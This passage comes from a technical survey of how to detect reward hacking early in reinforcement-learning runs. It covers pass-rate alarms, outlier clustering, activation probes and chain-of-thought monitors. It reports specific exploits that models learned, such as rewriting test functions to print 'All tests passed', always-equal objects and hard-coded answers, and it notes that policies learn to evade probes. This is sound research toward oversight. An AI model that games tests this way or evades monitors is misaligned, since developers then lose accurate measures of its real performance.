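Ordinary learning can also set off the alarm. Suppose the honest pass rate rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, which would take it from 20% to 50% in 300 steps. The baseline described above lags by about 35 steps, so it is 3.5 points too low, or 1.4 standard errors. The CUSUM then grows by about 0.9 per step and gives a false alarm within 6 steps. Fitting a trend to the earlier pass rates and measuring deviations from it prevents this, as long as the improvement is steady.

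Sometimes the improvement is sudden. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles in an invented programming language, where each program must sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. Before training, the model solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After a warm-up that gave credit for each test passed, the reward became all-or-nothing. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the programs passed every test. Then the model found the key strategy, and its success rate jumped to nearly 100%.

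A theoretical paper, *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), derives a similar plateau and jump for tasks that require increasingly long chains of reasoning. While the longer tasks earn almost no reward, training on shorter ones keeps improving the internal features that both need. Once the longer tasks become learnable, their reward rises within a few iterations.

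The two-option model in the previous section also predicts this resemblance, because it applies to any rare behaviour that earns more reward than the alternatives, whether that behaviour is an exploit or a correct new strategy. The shape of the jump is therefore poor evidence of which one has occurred. When a pass-rate alarm goes off, it is better to read the newly successful programs than to stop the run automatically.

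Some exploits barely raise the pass rate because they replace programs that were already passing. If honest attempts pass 80% of the time, each exploit adds only 0.2 passes on average, so about 38% of rollouts must exploit before the pass rate rises by the 7.5 points that trigger the alarm. In the two-option model, the exploit also spreads more slowly in this case, so about 8 steps remain after the alarm before half of rollouts exploit.

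*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports a coding run in which the score and real performance diverged over a long stretch of training. The reward was the fraction of an incomplete set of tests that a program passed, and the policy could exploit three weaknesses in the test software. One weakness let a program pass by using an object that compares as equal to anything. The pass rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

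Outright exploits became persistent only at about step 164, after making up at least a quarter of rollouts at two evaluations in a row. Before that, Beigi and colleagues saw a growing share of programs that passed the proxy tests but only some of the complete tests. The eventual jump in the proxy pass rate was therefore smaller, because part of the rise had already happened and some exploits replaced programs that the proxy already accepted.

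### Attempts that fail at first

A policy may try an exploit before it works, but the exploit affects the pass rate only when it works. Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, studied two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems. They chose models from before reinforcement learning with automatic checks became standard, so that any hacking would come from their own runs. The rewards and the loophole were the same as in the main runs of Deng and colleagues. The policy could overwrite the test function, run_tests(), although the prompt never encouraged it to.

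Over roughly the first 10 steps, the policy rewrote the test function in many rollouts but earned little reward, because it filled the new function with its own test cases and its solution failed them. From about step 10 to step 25, it mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems, with limited success. From about step 25, it went back to rewriting the tests, replacing the checks with statements that only printed a message such as "All tests passed". This always worked, and it dominated the rest of training. Wu and Tang saw the same three phases with five random seeds for each model.

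Models trained with the loophole were much worse at solving problems honestly than models trained without it. Without write access to the tests, the Phi model trained with the loophole solved 1.2% of the held-out problems, compared with 15.2% for the one trained without it. For the Llama models, the figures were 1.9% and 6.8%.

Wu and Tang thought the exploit returned because honest solutions earned so little reward, and they tested this in two ways. When they used easy and medium problems, the Phi model kept solving them honestly and never returned to the exploit, but the Llama model, which solved fewer of them, did. They then limited the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, with limits from 50 down to 10. Lower limits made the exploit take over sooner in both models. The second test is stronger evidence because it changes the amount of honest reward without changing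 the problems.

A developer who knows about a loophole can count attempts to use it, whether or not they succeed. In the running example, a simple text search could find every program that defines run_tests(). Counting can give much earlier warning than the pass rate. At the starting rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one step in 3,000 would contain two or more uses of the exploit. When the exploit reaches 1% of rollouts, a step has about a 70% chance of containing at least two. An alarm on two attempts would therefore tend to go off about 23 steps before the exploit reaches half of rollouts, which is twice as much warning as a three-standard-error jump in the pass rate would give.

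Wu and Tang's runs also show how a count of test rewrites can mislead. Their policies often rewrote the tests from the first step, so an alarm on any attempt would have gone off immediately. Some of those early rewrites may have been real attempts at testing, since programmers often write tests for their own code. The count then fell between steps 10 and 25, just before the exploit took over. Counting test functions that check nothing separately from those that check something would have been more informative, because the functions that check nothing were the ones that spread.

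Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different loophole, in which a program could earn full reward by passing only the examples shown in the prompt. At the start of training, ordinary wrong solutions were fairly common among the programs that did this, and clear hard-coding of the example answers was much rarer. Hard-coding eventually dominated training, so the most common suspicious behaviour early on is not always the one to worry about.

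A fall in the number of hacks doesn't prove that a model is safe, because the hacking can return. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used open models to reproduce an Anthropic study of reward hacking in its own coding environments. Some of their models learned to hack, stopped, and later learned to hack again.

### Signals from inside the model

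Wu and Tang also looked for the exploit in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences for each of three concepts: taking shortcuts, deception, and awareness of being evaluated. The sentences in a pair were as alike as possible except for the concept, and none were about programming. For each concept, they averaged the difference in activations within each of 60 pairs to get a direction, which correctly sorted the other 20 pairs.

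The score along the shortcut direction rose with the hacking rate and stayed level in runs without write access. The other two directions tracked hacking less well. The shortcut score is therefore a plausible detector that does not depend on a list of known exploits, but Wu and Tang do not report that it rose before the hacking rate did. In a second experiment, they reduced the reward of rollouts with high shortcut scores, which lowered the final hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9% for Phi and from 78.9% to 15.1% for Llama.

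At each saved checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a fixed set of wrong programs that the proxy tests accepted, and asked it whether each program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The share of programs for which the model gave strong answers to all three questions passed 35% near step 124, about 40 steps before persistent exploitation. The researchers call the 35% threshold descriptive and say that nearby thresholds give the same order of events. A new run would better test whether the threshold works as an alarm. The method also requires a set of known exploits.

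### How fast exploits climb in practice

The growth rate in the running example is realistic for at least one small experiment. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a run in which researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. They repeated the run with different words. The last column below is calculated from the reported figures, assuming steady growth.

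| Rewarded word | Share of responses before training | Steps to reach 50% | Average rise in log-odds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |

The two most common words in the table grew at almost the same rate, close to the 0.2 in the running example. The rarer words grew more slowly on average, which would be expected if the policy first had to find them or if learning is slower while success is rare. The exact order of the rarest three deserves little weight because their starting shares match counts of three, two and one in 640 responses.

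Prime Intellect also varied the difficulty of the visible task, which was to follow a list of writing rules that software could check. The secret word was "silver". When the policy had to satisfy every rule to earn any visible reward, it almost never did, and "silver" reached half of responses in 38 steps. When seven rules each earned partial credit, the policy could improve gradually, and "silver" took 77 steps to reach half of responses. This agrees with Wu and Tang's finding about scarce honest reward. But Prime Intellect also found fast exploitation when the visible task was too easy, because a policy that already had full marks on that task could gain more reward only by using the word.

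*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how earlier training can make exploits appear sooner. The models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, but they could also edit the target or the program that checked the answer. Only two of eight models learned to cheat when they went straight into reinforcement learning. The researchers then retrained the other six, first having them imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which cheated. Several of the six went on to exploit the checker within 100 steps, and the cheating rates of two of them peaked between 80% and 90%.

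Those curves are rolling averages, so they show when cheating began more reliably than how many steps it took to take over. Khalifa and colleagues also found that real performance levelled off or fell as cheating began. In the models where it fell, some of the cheating replaced correct answers, which would have made the jump in the pass rate smaller.

### Predicting the onset before the run

If developers knew roughly when an exploit would take over, they could check the run more closely around that time. Prime Intellect's table suggests that the exploit's starting frequency might be enough to predict this, but Deng and colleagues found that it was not enough in their 325 runs, which covered 33 combinations of model, prompt order and training settings. Some policies that started with a higher hacking rate took longer to reach the onset, the step at which half of rollouts are hacks. The onset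 also varied widely for the same starting policy when the learning rate, prompt order or number of rollouts changed. It tended to come earlier with more rollouts per prompt, presumably because the policy found the exploit sooner.

The SimHack simulator stores the probabilities of a correct program, a hack, and anything else for each prompt. At each simulated step, it draws rollouts from these probabilities, scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt, and adjusts the probabilities. It uses real runs to learn how a reward for a behaviour on one prompt changes behaviour on other prompts.

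Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 24% when using five real runs to predict another five. The simulator also uses less compute. Its ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, while one run of the larger model took about 49.

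The simulator's average error of 11.3% is slightly too low because one of the eight recipes, with a low learning rate, has an error of exactly zero for both methods. This would happen if none of its runs reached half, since Deng and colleagues assign the last step of training as the onset for such runs. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%. These errors are for the median of several runs, so a single run could easily be further off. For an onset near step 130, even a 13% error is 17 steps, longer than the warning from a jump in the pass rate. The forecast is therefore more useful for choosing a safer recipe or planning expensive checks than for replacing an alarm.

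### Why a judge's average score rarely jumps

In judge-graded training, the closest equivalent to the pass rate is the judge's average score. It can jump if a single error adds a lot to the score, as in the runs where Wang and colleagues gave a 0.5 bonus for a quirk that spread quickly. Gradual drift does not produce a jump. In the earlier example with 30 slightly over-rewarded features, the proxy-gold gap widens by only about 0.001 per step. With 256 rollouts and a standard deviation of 0.2 between scores, that change is less than a tenth of the average score's standard error.

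Pooling can make such a slow rise visible, but a developer would still not know what caused it. The score is supposed to rise during training, and a baseline that follows the trend to allow for real improvement will absorb the drift as well. In the previous section's model of drift, the score also rises about 12 times faster early in training, when most of the rise is real improvement, than later, when most of it is error. An alarm for unusually fast growth would therefore tend to go off during the early improvement and miss the later drift.

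The change can be small. In Wang and colleagues' slowest run, the bonus added only 0.05 to the average score in 140 steps, assuming the three-part layout spread through all responses as slowly as through the high-scoring ones. The proxy reward kept climbing after the onset, but the final policy scored 27.3 on a separate instruction-following benchmark, down from 31.7 before training.

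## Clusters of anomalous samples

An exploit often first appears as a small group of similar, high-scoring responses that look unlike the starting model's. A dozen such responses barely change an average over 256 rollouts, but a developer can detect them by counting them.

Developers can look for these groups by searching the text or code for repeated strings or edits to test files. A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers before scoring it, and the lists for exploits may be far from those for ordinary responses. The policy's activations may also differ when it writes an exploit.

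### Counting outliers in the running example

Suppose a detector flags 1% of the starting model's responses as outliers, and also flags every use of the exploit in the running example. Before the exploit appears, a step of 256 rollouts contains two or three outliers on average. When the exploit reaches 5% of rollouts, a step contains about 15. At that point the pass rate has risen by only 4 points, or 1.6 standard errors, which is too little to trigger an alarm.

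An alarm that goes off at nine outliers gives a false alarm about once every 800 steps. The expected number of outliers reaches nine when 2.5% of rollouts use the exploit, which is 18 steps before half of them do.

Counting only the outliers that pass the tests gives a little more warning. If honest outliers pass 20% of the time, like other honest attempts, a step contains about 0.5 passing honest outliers on average. The alarm can then go off at four passing outliers, with a false alarm about once in 520 steps.

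| Alarm | Exploit share when it goes off | Steps until half of rollouts exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate jumps by three standard errors | 9% | 11 |
| CUSUM of the pass rate | 7% | 13 |
| Nine outliers | 2.5% | 18 |
| Four outliers that pass | 1.4% | 21 |
| Two uses of a known exploit | 1% | 23 |

An outlier alarm also leaves fewer responses to read. When the outlier count reaches nine, six or seven of the nine flagged responses are exploits, whereas a jump of three standard errors in the pass rate leaves 70 passing programs to check, of which about 24 are exploits.

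These figures apply when outliers occur independently. But the 16 rollouts for one prompt resemble each other, so a single odd prompt can produce several outliers at once. A group of outliers from many unrelated prompts is better evidence of an exploit than a group of the same size from one prompt.

The more important assumption is that exploits are outliers in the space the detector uses. If they aren't, the count stays near two or three however common they become.

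### Signatures in the output

The simplest detectors search the output. A developer can search for programs that redefine run_tests(), edits to a test file, or programs that return the example answers without computing them.

Counting duplicate responses can reveal an exploit that nobody has listed, because good answers to different questions are rarely identical. Such a count would have exposed the "Thought Process:" exploit that Zhao and colleagues described, even if nobody knew about the judge's weakness.

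Searching for unknown patterns requires a higher threshold, because some strings will become more common by chance. Suppose a developer tracks 10,000 strings, each of which appears in 1 in 1,000 of the starting model's responses. An alarm set at six uses of any one string could go off falsely as often as once in about 320 steps. Raising the threshold to seven uses reduces that to about once in 9,000 steps. In the running example, an exploit with a distinctive string reaches seven uses about 18 steps before it reaches half of rollouts, compared with 23 steps for a search for a known string.

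Exact matching fails when the policy words the same trick differently each time, but a language model can still compare the responses. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), a detector model reads a group of coding transcripts together, lists the positions of the outliers, and describes any exploit in its own words. The benchmark's 517 transcripts average 26.5 messages each, so reading every rollout this way would take a lot of compute. Comparison within a group also becomes less useful once most of the group exploits, since the honest attempts are then the outliers. Adding some of the starting model's transcripts to each group would help.

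*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used a similar comparison to describe patterns. A language model compared rollouts with control responses and listed features that distinguished the rollouts, such as printed test results with labels. The procedure then merged duplicate features and checked every rollout for each one. Wong and colleagues used it to study which exploits had fooled a judge, but a developer could also use it during a run to find what the members of a new cluster have in common.

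### Outliers inside a reward model

Open-ended responses rarely contain a sign of an exploit as clear as a rewritten test function. The most developed cluster method for these responses comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The policy then trains on the reward model's scores.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, changed the reward model so that it has to compress each response before scoring it. An encoder turns the response X into a short list of numbers S, and a small network computes the score from S alone. Training the reward model maximises

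I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y)

where Y is the human preference and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards S for predicting the preference. The second penalises S for keeping other details of the response, and β sets the size of the penalty.

The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each number in S, and the system adds random noise with that variance. A penalty keeps these distributions close to a standard normal distribution. Recording more about a response increases the penalty, which favors dropping details that do not help predict the preference. Length, for example, often correlates with human approval without causing it, and policies trained on this reward model wrote shorter responses than policies trained on an ordinary one.

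Miao and colleagues noticed that over-optimised responses lay far from the starting model's responses in this compressed space. Their first measure of this was the Cluster Separation Index. It groups the current policy's responses with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that does not need the number of clusters in advance. It then finds the distance d from the centre of each cluster to the nearest response of the starting model, and adds up

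CSI = n₁d₁ + n₂d₂ + … + nₖdₖ

where n is the number of responses in a cluster. Suppose 256 responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.1, for an index of about 26. If 10 of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 8, the index rises to about 105, although 96% of the responses have not changed.

In a run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. The index is a sum over responses, so the same jump would be larger in a run with more responses per measurement, and there is no natural threshold for an alarm. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the method has some delay and requires generating responses to a separate set of test prompts.

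### The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability

A later version, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaces the index with a share of responses. It first computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the starting model's responses in the compressed space. For each new response s, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

With a single dimension, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. With more dimensions, it also accounts for how much the starting responses vary in each direction. When Miao and colleagues tried straight-line distance instead, exploits and normal responses overlapped heavily.

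If the starting responses follow a multivariate normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per dimension. Each response then has a p-value, the probability that a response from the starting model would lie at least as far away. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of responses with a p-value below 0.01. The MOP should be about 1% before training, like the detector in the running example.

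With 128 dimensions, one of the sizes Miao and colleagues used, the average D² is 128 and the threshold is about 168. Shifting a response by two standard deviations in one direction adds only 4 to its expected D², which raises its chance of being an outlier from 1% to about 2%. The shift has to exceed six standard deviations to give the response an even chance. MOP is therefore much better at finding a few very strange responses than many slightly strange ones.

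The 1% figure also depends on the data fitting the theory. Miao and colleagues adjust the compressed representations so that neighbouring responses stay close together and exploits stand out more. They also discard starting responses that lie far from the centre, to bring the rest closer to a normal distribution. This can shrink the estimated spread, so more than 1% of honest responses may count as outliers. A developer can measure the actual rate on fresh responses from the starting model before relying on the alarm.

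The tests cover four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 sets of prompts. In all 60 combinations, the responses that GPT-4 labelled as exploits were mostly outliers, while the trained policy's other responses stayed close to those of the starting policy. MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply in runs with ordinary reward models. Miao and colleagues show this pattern for all four models on three sets of prompts, and for Llama2-7B on all 15.

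GPT-4 checked only for severe repetition, needless refusal, and straying from the question. These faults are easy to spot, so the tests provide little evidence about fluent responses with subtle errors. The sharp rise in MOP coincided with the appearance of outliers, but this adds little evidence because MOP counts outliers. Early stopping provides more independent evidence. On two sets of prompts, Miao and colleagues used MOP to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B with an ordinary reward model. GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy's responses to the starting model's more often than it preferred the responses of fully trained policies, with or without a KL penalty.

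Miao and colleagues also caution that this pattern is specific to their compressed space. In an ordinary reward model, exploits were scattered among normal responses and many outliers were harmless, so a developer cannot apply MOP to just any reward model. But the compressed model does not have to supply the training reward, since Miao and colleagues also used it to examine policies trained on other reward models. A developer with a rubric judge could train a compressed model as a separate detector, but would need suitable preference data and would have to run the detector on every response to be checked.

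### Probes of the policy's activations

A probe, such as Wu and Tang's "shortcut" direction, is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Unlike an outlier test, it usually needs labelled examples of exploits and honest responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) found that simple probes easily detected reward hacking. The paper is about deployed models, so it does not show how early a probe would detect reward hacking during training.

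A developer may also learn nothing from a probe that the text does not already show. In one small experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO on arithmetic problems. A faulty checker accepted both the correct answer and the number produced by treating every minus sign as a plus. At first, the policy never found this exploit. The experimenter then put the wrong number in the prompt as a "previous attempt", added an example that copied it, and made the problems longer. After these changes, copying rose from 0% to 100% of responses in about five steps.

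A linear probe separated exploits, in which the policy copied its answer, from honest responses with an AUC of 0.998, meaning it ranked a random exploit above a random honest response 99.8% of the time. But a program that compared the answer with the number in the prompt classified every response correctly. Before the policy wrote anything, the probe's AUC was only 0.565, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

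The experimenter then tried to produce an exploit that would be harder to see, by rewarding only responses that showed some working. The policy could have written plausible steps that led to the wrong number, but it learned to do the arithmetic instead, so the probe was never tested on the kind of exploit where it would be most useful. The experiment used a tiny model and one run per setting, and a stronger model might write convincing false working.

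Wong and colleagues tested probes on a harder task. Their 4-billion-parameter policy wrote biographies for a reward that combined detail, accuracy and quality, and learned to add many facts at the expense of truth. A probe detected 68% of exploits in its training data, but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

A drop of that size would shorten the warning considerably in the running example. If the probe wrongly flags 5% of honest rollouts, Wong and colleagues' usual setting, an alarm needs 25 flags in one step to keep false alarms to about one in 830 steps. With a probe that detects 68% of exploits, the alarm goes off about 13 steps before exploits make up half of rollouts. With one that detects 30%, it goes off 7 steps before, which is less warning than the pass rate gives. Wong and colleagues also found that policies can learn to evade a probe when its output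 affects the reward, so a probe used as an alarm should not be part of the reward.

### A sparse-autoencoder monitor

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, presented at ICLR 2026) describes a reward-hacking monitor that uses sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A linear classifier uses the features at each token to estimate the probability of reward hacking. The monitor averages these estimates over the response and the model's last four layers, and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

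The researchers fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each one, they made a version trained entirely on examples of reward hacking and a version trained on ordinary instructions. They trained the classifier to tell these two versions apart, then tested it on versions whose training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking examples.

GPT-4o supplied the reference labels. On the versions trained with at least some reward-hacking data, the monitor's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Even when only 5% of the training data was reward hacking, the score was 0.76 for Llama and about 0.9 for the other two models. These scores are encouraging for early detection because the classifier had never seen a version trained on mixed data. But its training labels recorded which version wrote each response, so it may have partly learned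 differences in style between the two datasets.

The signal often appeared before a response was complete, so a monitor might be able to stop a bad response partway through. It was strongest near the start of the written reasoning in Llama and near the end in Qwen. The results don't show how many training steps of warning the signal would give, because Wilhelm and colleagues compared separately fine-tuned models and did not follow an exploit as it spread through one run.

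### Failures on individual prompts

Some failures may be visible only when one follows the same prompts through training. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) compared responses to 64 prompts at successive checkpoints of small policies, about the size of GPT-2. It counted a case as reward hacking if the reward model's score rose from one checkpoint to the next while the score from a separate judge, Claude, fell.

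In one case, an early response to a question about tax software recommended TurboTax and H&R Block. A later response recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax", which do not exist. The reward model's score rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while Claude's score fell from 6 to 2 out of 10.

In 3 of 12 training settings, individual prompts showed reward hacking even though the averages showed none between any two checkpoints. In one of these settings, 19 of 256 comparisons met the definition of reward hacking.

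But many of these cases may be noise. In the setting with the most reward hacking, the reward rose and the judge's score fell in 37 of 256 comparisons, and the reverse happened in 30. Both scores rose in 26 and both fell in 27. These are roughly the numbers we would expect if the two scores moved randomly and independently of each other.

The failures also show little sign of clustering on particular prompts. Abahana reports that 38 of the 64 prompts had reward hacking more than once. With 127 cases in total, about the same number would be expected by chance. A useful alarm would have to show that reward hacking is clearly more common than its reverse, or that the same prompts fail repeatedly more often than expected by chance.

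Abahana also trained a classifier to predict reward hacking from measurements at the earlier checkpoint, including the scores, response length and repetition. Its AUC was 0.821. It caught 79% of future cases, but only 17% of its warnings were right, so it is better suited to choosing which responses to review than to stopping a run. The same prompts and training runs appeared in both its training and test data, so it may do worse on a new run.

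### Drift without a new cluster

Outlier counts work poorly for detecting gradual drift. In the earlier example of drift, training slowly raises the share of responses with a stock phrase from 10% to 50%. Responses with the phrase were already part of the starting distribution, so the existing group grows and no new cluster appears.

This can also happen when onset is abrupt. In the HealthBench run of Wang and colleagues where the exploit was a closing phrase, the phrase was already common before it spread quickly. An outlier test that treats the phrase as normal would miss the exploit.

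A developer can instead group the starting model's responses by their features and track the size of each group. The stock phrase's share rises by three standard errors after about 51 steps, when it reaches 15.6% of responses. It takes about 170 more steps to reach half. Slow growth like this leaves plenty of time, but many useful features also become more common during training, so a group's growth does not show whether the change is good or bad. The mix of groups can also stay the same while the total grows, as the mix of judge errors roughly did in the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues.

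Drift can still create outliers if many small errors accumulate in the same responses. If 30 independent features each appear in 10% of starting responses, a response contains 3 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6. If each feature later appears in 50% of responses, the average rises to 15, which is more than seven of the starting standard deviations higher. An outlier test could detect this if the representation it uses records those features. A compressed reward model might discard them as irrelevant to human preferences.

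### Harmless new styles

Training is supposed to change the policy, so some new clusters are harmless. A policy might start putting its answer in a table, or adopt a programming library that the starting model rarely used. It might also discover a better method, as Sun and colleagues' policy did. That policy's successful programs would probably have looked like a new, high-scoring cluster.

Other runs may therefore produce harmless outliers more often than the tests by Miao and colleagues did. Normal responses in those tests stayed close to the starting model's, but a run that teaches a new format or skill could move most responses away. Updating the baseline during training would reduce these false alarms, but a slowly spreading exploit would then become part of the baseline.

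A safer approach is to keep the original baseline and record which clusters someone has already checked. When a new cluster appears, the developer can read a few of its responses or score them with a more trusted grader. If they are good, the developer can ignore later alarms about that cluster unless the quality of its responses changes. The check has to cover quality as well as style, because responses that contain an exploit can have a harmless format and fall into a cluster that the developer has already approved.

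## Chain-of-thought monitors

Reasoning models write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A chain-of-thought monitor is a second model that reads this text and flags signs of exploitation. It could flag an exploit the first time the policy tries it, even if the attempt fails and earns no reward. The pass rate cannot reveal such an attempt, and a text search can find only exploits that somebody has already listed.

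### The case for reading the reasoning

The argument for these monitors is that a complicated exploit takes planning, the policy does that planning in its written reasoning, and a monitor can recognise the plan there, so the monitor detects the intent to exploit before the exploit succeeds. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring in general as a similar chain of five conditions and treats the earliest one that does not hold as the point where monitoring first failed.

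In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had one language model read another's reasoning and flag exploits in coding tasks. This worked better than monitoring outcomes alone, as Wang, Joshi and colleagues recount in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025). A few months after the OpenAI work, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended investing in such monitors but warned that the opportunity might be fragile.

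OpenAI then tested a wider range of models. In almost every setting, monitors that were given the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that were given only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did little to make models harder to monitor.

These results are out of date because the newest models differ in relevant ways. They also leave open whether a monitor would catch the first few exploits, which would give a developer the most warning. A monitor can miss those and still do well on exploits in general.

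### Early exploits without a plan

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tracked exploits from when they were very rare. It built 1,200 coding problems around 26 kinds of exploit. Each problem came with a faulty checker vulnerable to one kind of exploit, a secure checker for comparison, and a hint with enough information to carry out the exploit. One faulty checker skipped all its tests if the program contained a certain phrase. Another left the expected answers in a module that the program could import.

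The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open model with 20 billion parameters, on examples of some kinds of exploit and tested it on others. They saved checkpoints at intervals and, for the early ones, sampled 64 responses to each test problem so that they could measure exploit rates well below 1%.

They then searched the reasoning behind successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained no such words in three of the four exploits they examined at checkpoint 6, in 35 of 56 (62.5%) at checkpoint 15, and in 32 of 192 (16.7%) at checkpoint 44, when the model exploited the checker in 6.6% of responses.

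The words also began to appear earlier in the reasoning. When they occurred, the first one typically came 74% of the way through at checkpoint 15 and 41% of the way through at checkpoint 44. EleutherAI concludes that the early exploits looked accidental, with ordinary reasoning that happened to end in a program the faulty checker accepted, and that only later ones looked deliberate.

This counts against the claim that exploits begin with a plan. The figure for checkpoint 6 is weak evidence because it is based on four exploits, but the figure for checkpoint 15 is harder to dismiss. However, a word search is a crude monitor because it can miss reasoning that describes a trick in full without calling it a trick. A language model might recognise such a description.

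The running example gives an idea of how much warning time this would lose. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of honest rollouts and caught every exploit would match the outlier detector in the previous section, whose alarm goes off 18 steps before the exploit reaches half of rollouts. If the monitor caught only the exploits with telltale words, and the share of exploits with such words rose with the exploit rate as it did in EleutherAI's model, the alarm would go off 13 to 17 steps before that point. Even a 17-step warning is slightly worse than a good outlier detector gives, and a 13-step warning is no better than that from a CUSUM of the pass rate, which needs no second model.

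### Estimating exploits that are still rare

EleutherAI's main aim was to measure an exploit's probability before it shows up in ordinary samples. If a policy exploits once in 100,000 responses, a developer would need to sample about that many to see one example. Importance sampling is meant to estimate the probability from fewer responses by making the exploit more likely and then correcting the estimate for that increase.

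The researchers started the model's reasoning with a few words that tend to lead to an exploit, and let the model continue. If m is the number of attempts, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/m) × [E₁ p(y₁)/q(y₁) + … + Eₘ p(yₘ)/q(yₘ)]

where y is the opening, E is 1 if the attempt ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise, p(y) is the probability that the model would have written that opening unprompted, and q(y) is the probability of drawing it from the source of openings. Suppose the source produces an opening 1% of the time and the model would write it once in a million responses. Each exploit that follows counts as only one ten-thousandth of an exploit.

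The openings have to be natural, or their weights become negligible. EleutherAI therefore fine-tuned a second copy of the model on problems paired with exploits, without any reasoning. When this copy reasoned about a problem, it tended to reason in the original model's style towards an exploit. At the first checkpoint, 100-word openings from the copy led to exploits 18.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% for openings that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for the purpose.

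| Checkpoint | Measured exploit rate | Importance-sampling estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0.005% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 76 | 35% | 140% |
| 228 | 61% | 110% |

Early in training the estimates were too low by roughly two to five orders of magnitude. Later they were too high, even exceeding 100%, which is impossible for a probability. The early estimates were too low for the same reason that the words were missing. The openings steered the model towards deliberate exploitation, while most early exploits came from benign reasoning, so the method hardly ever sampled the kind of reasoning that produced them. A developer who used such an estimate to certify a run as safe could underestimate the probability of an exploit by a factor of 100,000.

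The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. For each kind of exploit, EleutherAI fitted a slope to the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints and used it to predict whether the exploit rate would ever pass 10%. Ranking by slope put all six cases that passed 10% above all ten that did not, an AUC of 1.00. The AUC was 0.82 with openings from an unrelated model and 0.52 with openings from Claude, which is about the same as guessing.

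EleutherAI warns that this test was too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from a model trained on ordinary coding and mathematics, so the method mostly had to distinguish a model trained on exploits from one that was not. In a real run, the hard part is predicting which of many possible exploits will emerge from the same training.

The experiment also used no reinforcement learning. EleutherAI had first tried reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but the models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Fine-tuning gives a model finished exploits to imitate, while a model trained with reinforcement learning has to find them by chance. The experiment therefore does not establish whether the first exploits found through reinforcement learning would also lack a plan.

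### Exploits that begin as mistakes

The coding runs of Beigi and colleagues did use reinforcement learning, and they show the same order. At step 40, the policy proposed using the object that compares as equal to anything to make sure the output matched the target, and treated the result as a solution. At step 80, it expressed doubt about whether this counted. By step 140, it wrote that the program did not do the sorting the task required, but that the tests would accept it.

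This example is consistent with the wider figures. The researchers classified the policy's reasoning about a fixed set of exploits. At step 40, 82% of the reasoning defended the exploit as a correct solution and 11% acknowledged that the output was wrong. At step 200, 14% defended the exploit and 74% acknowledged that the output was wrong.

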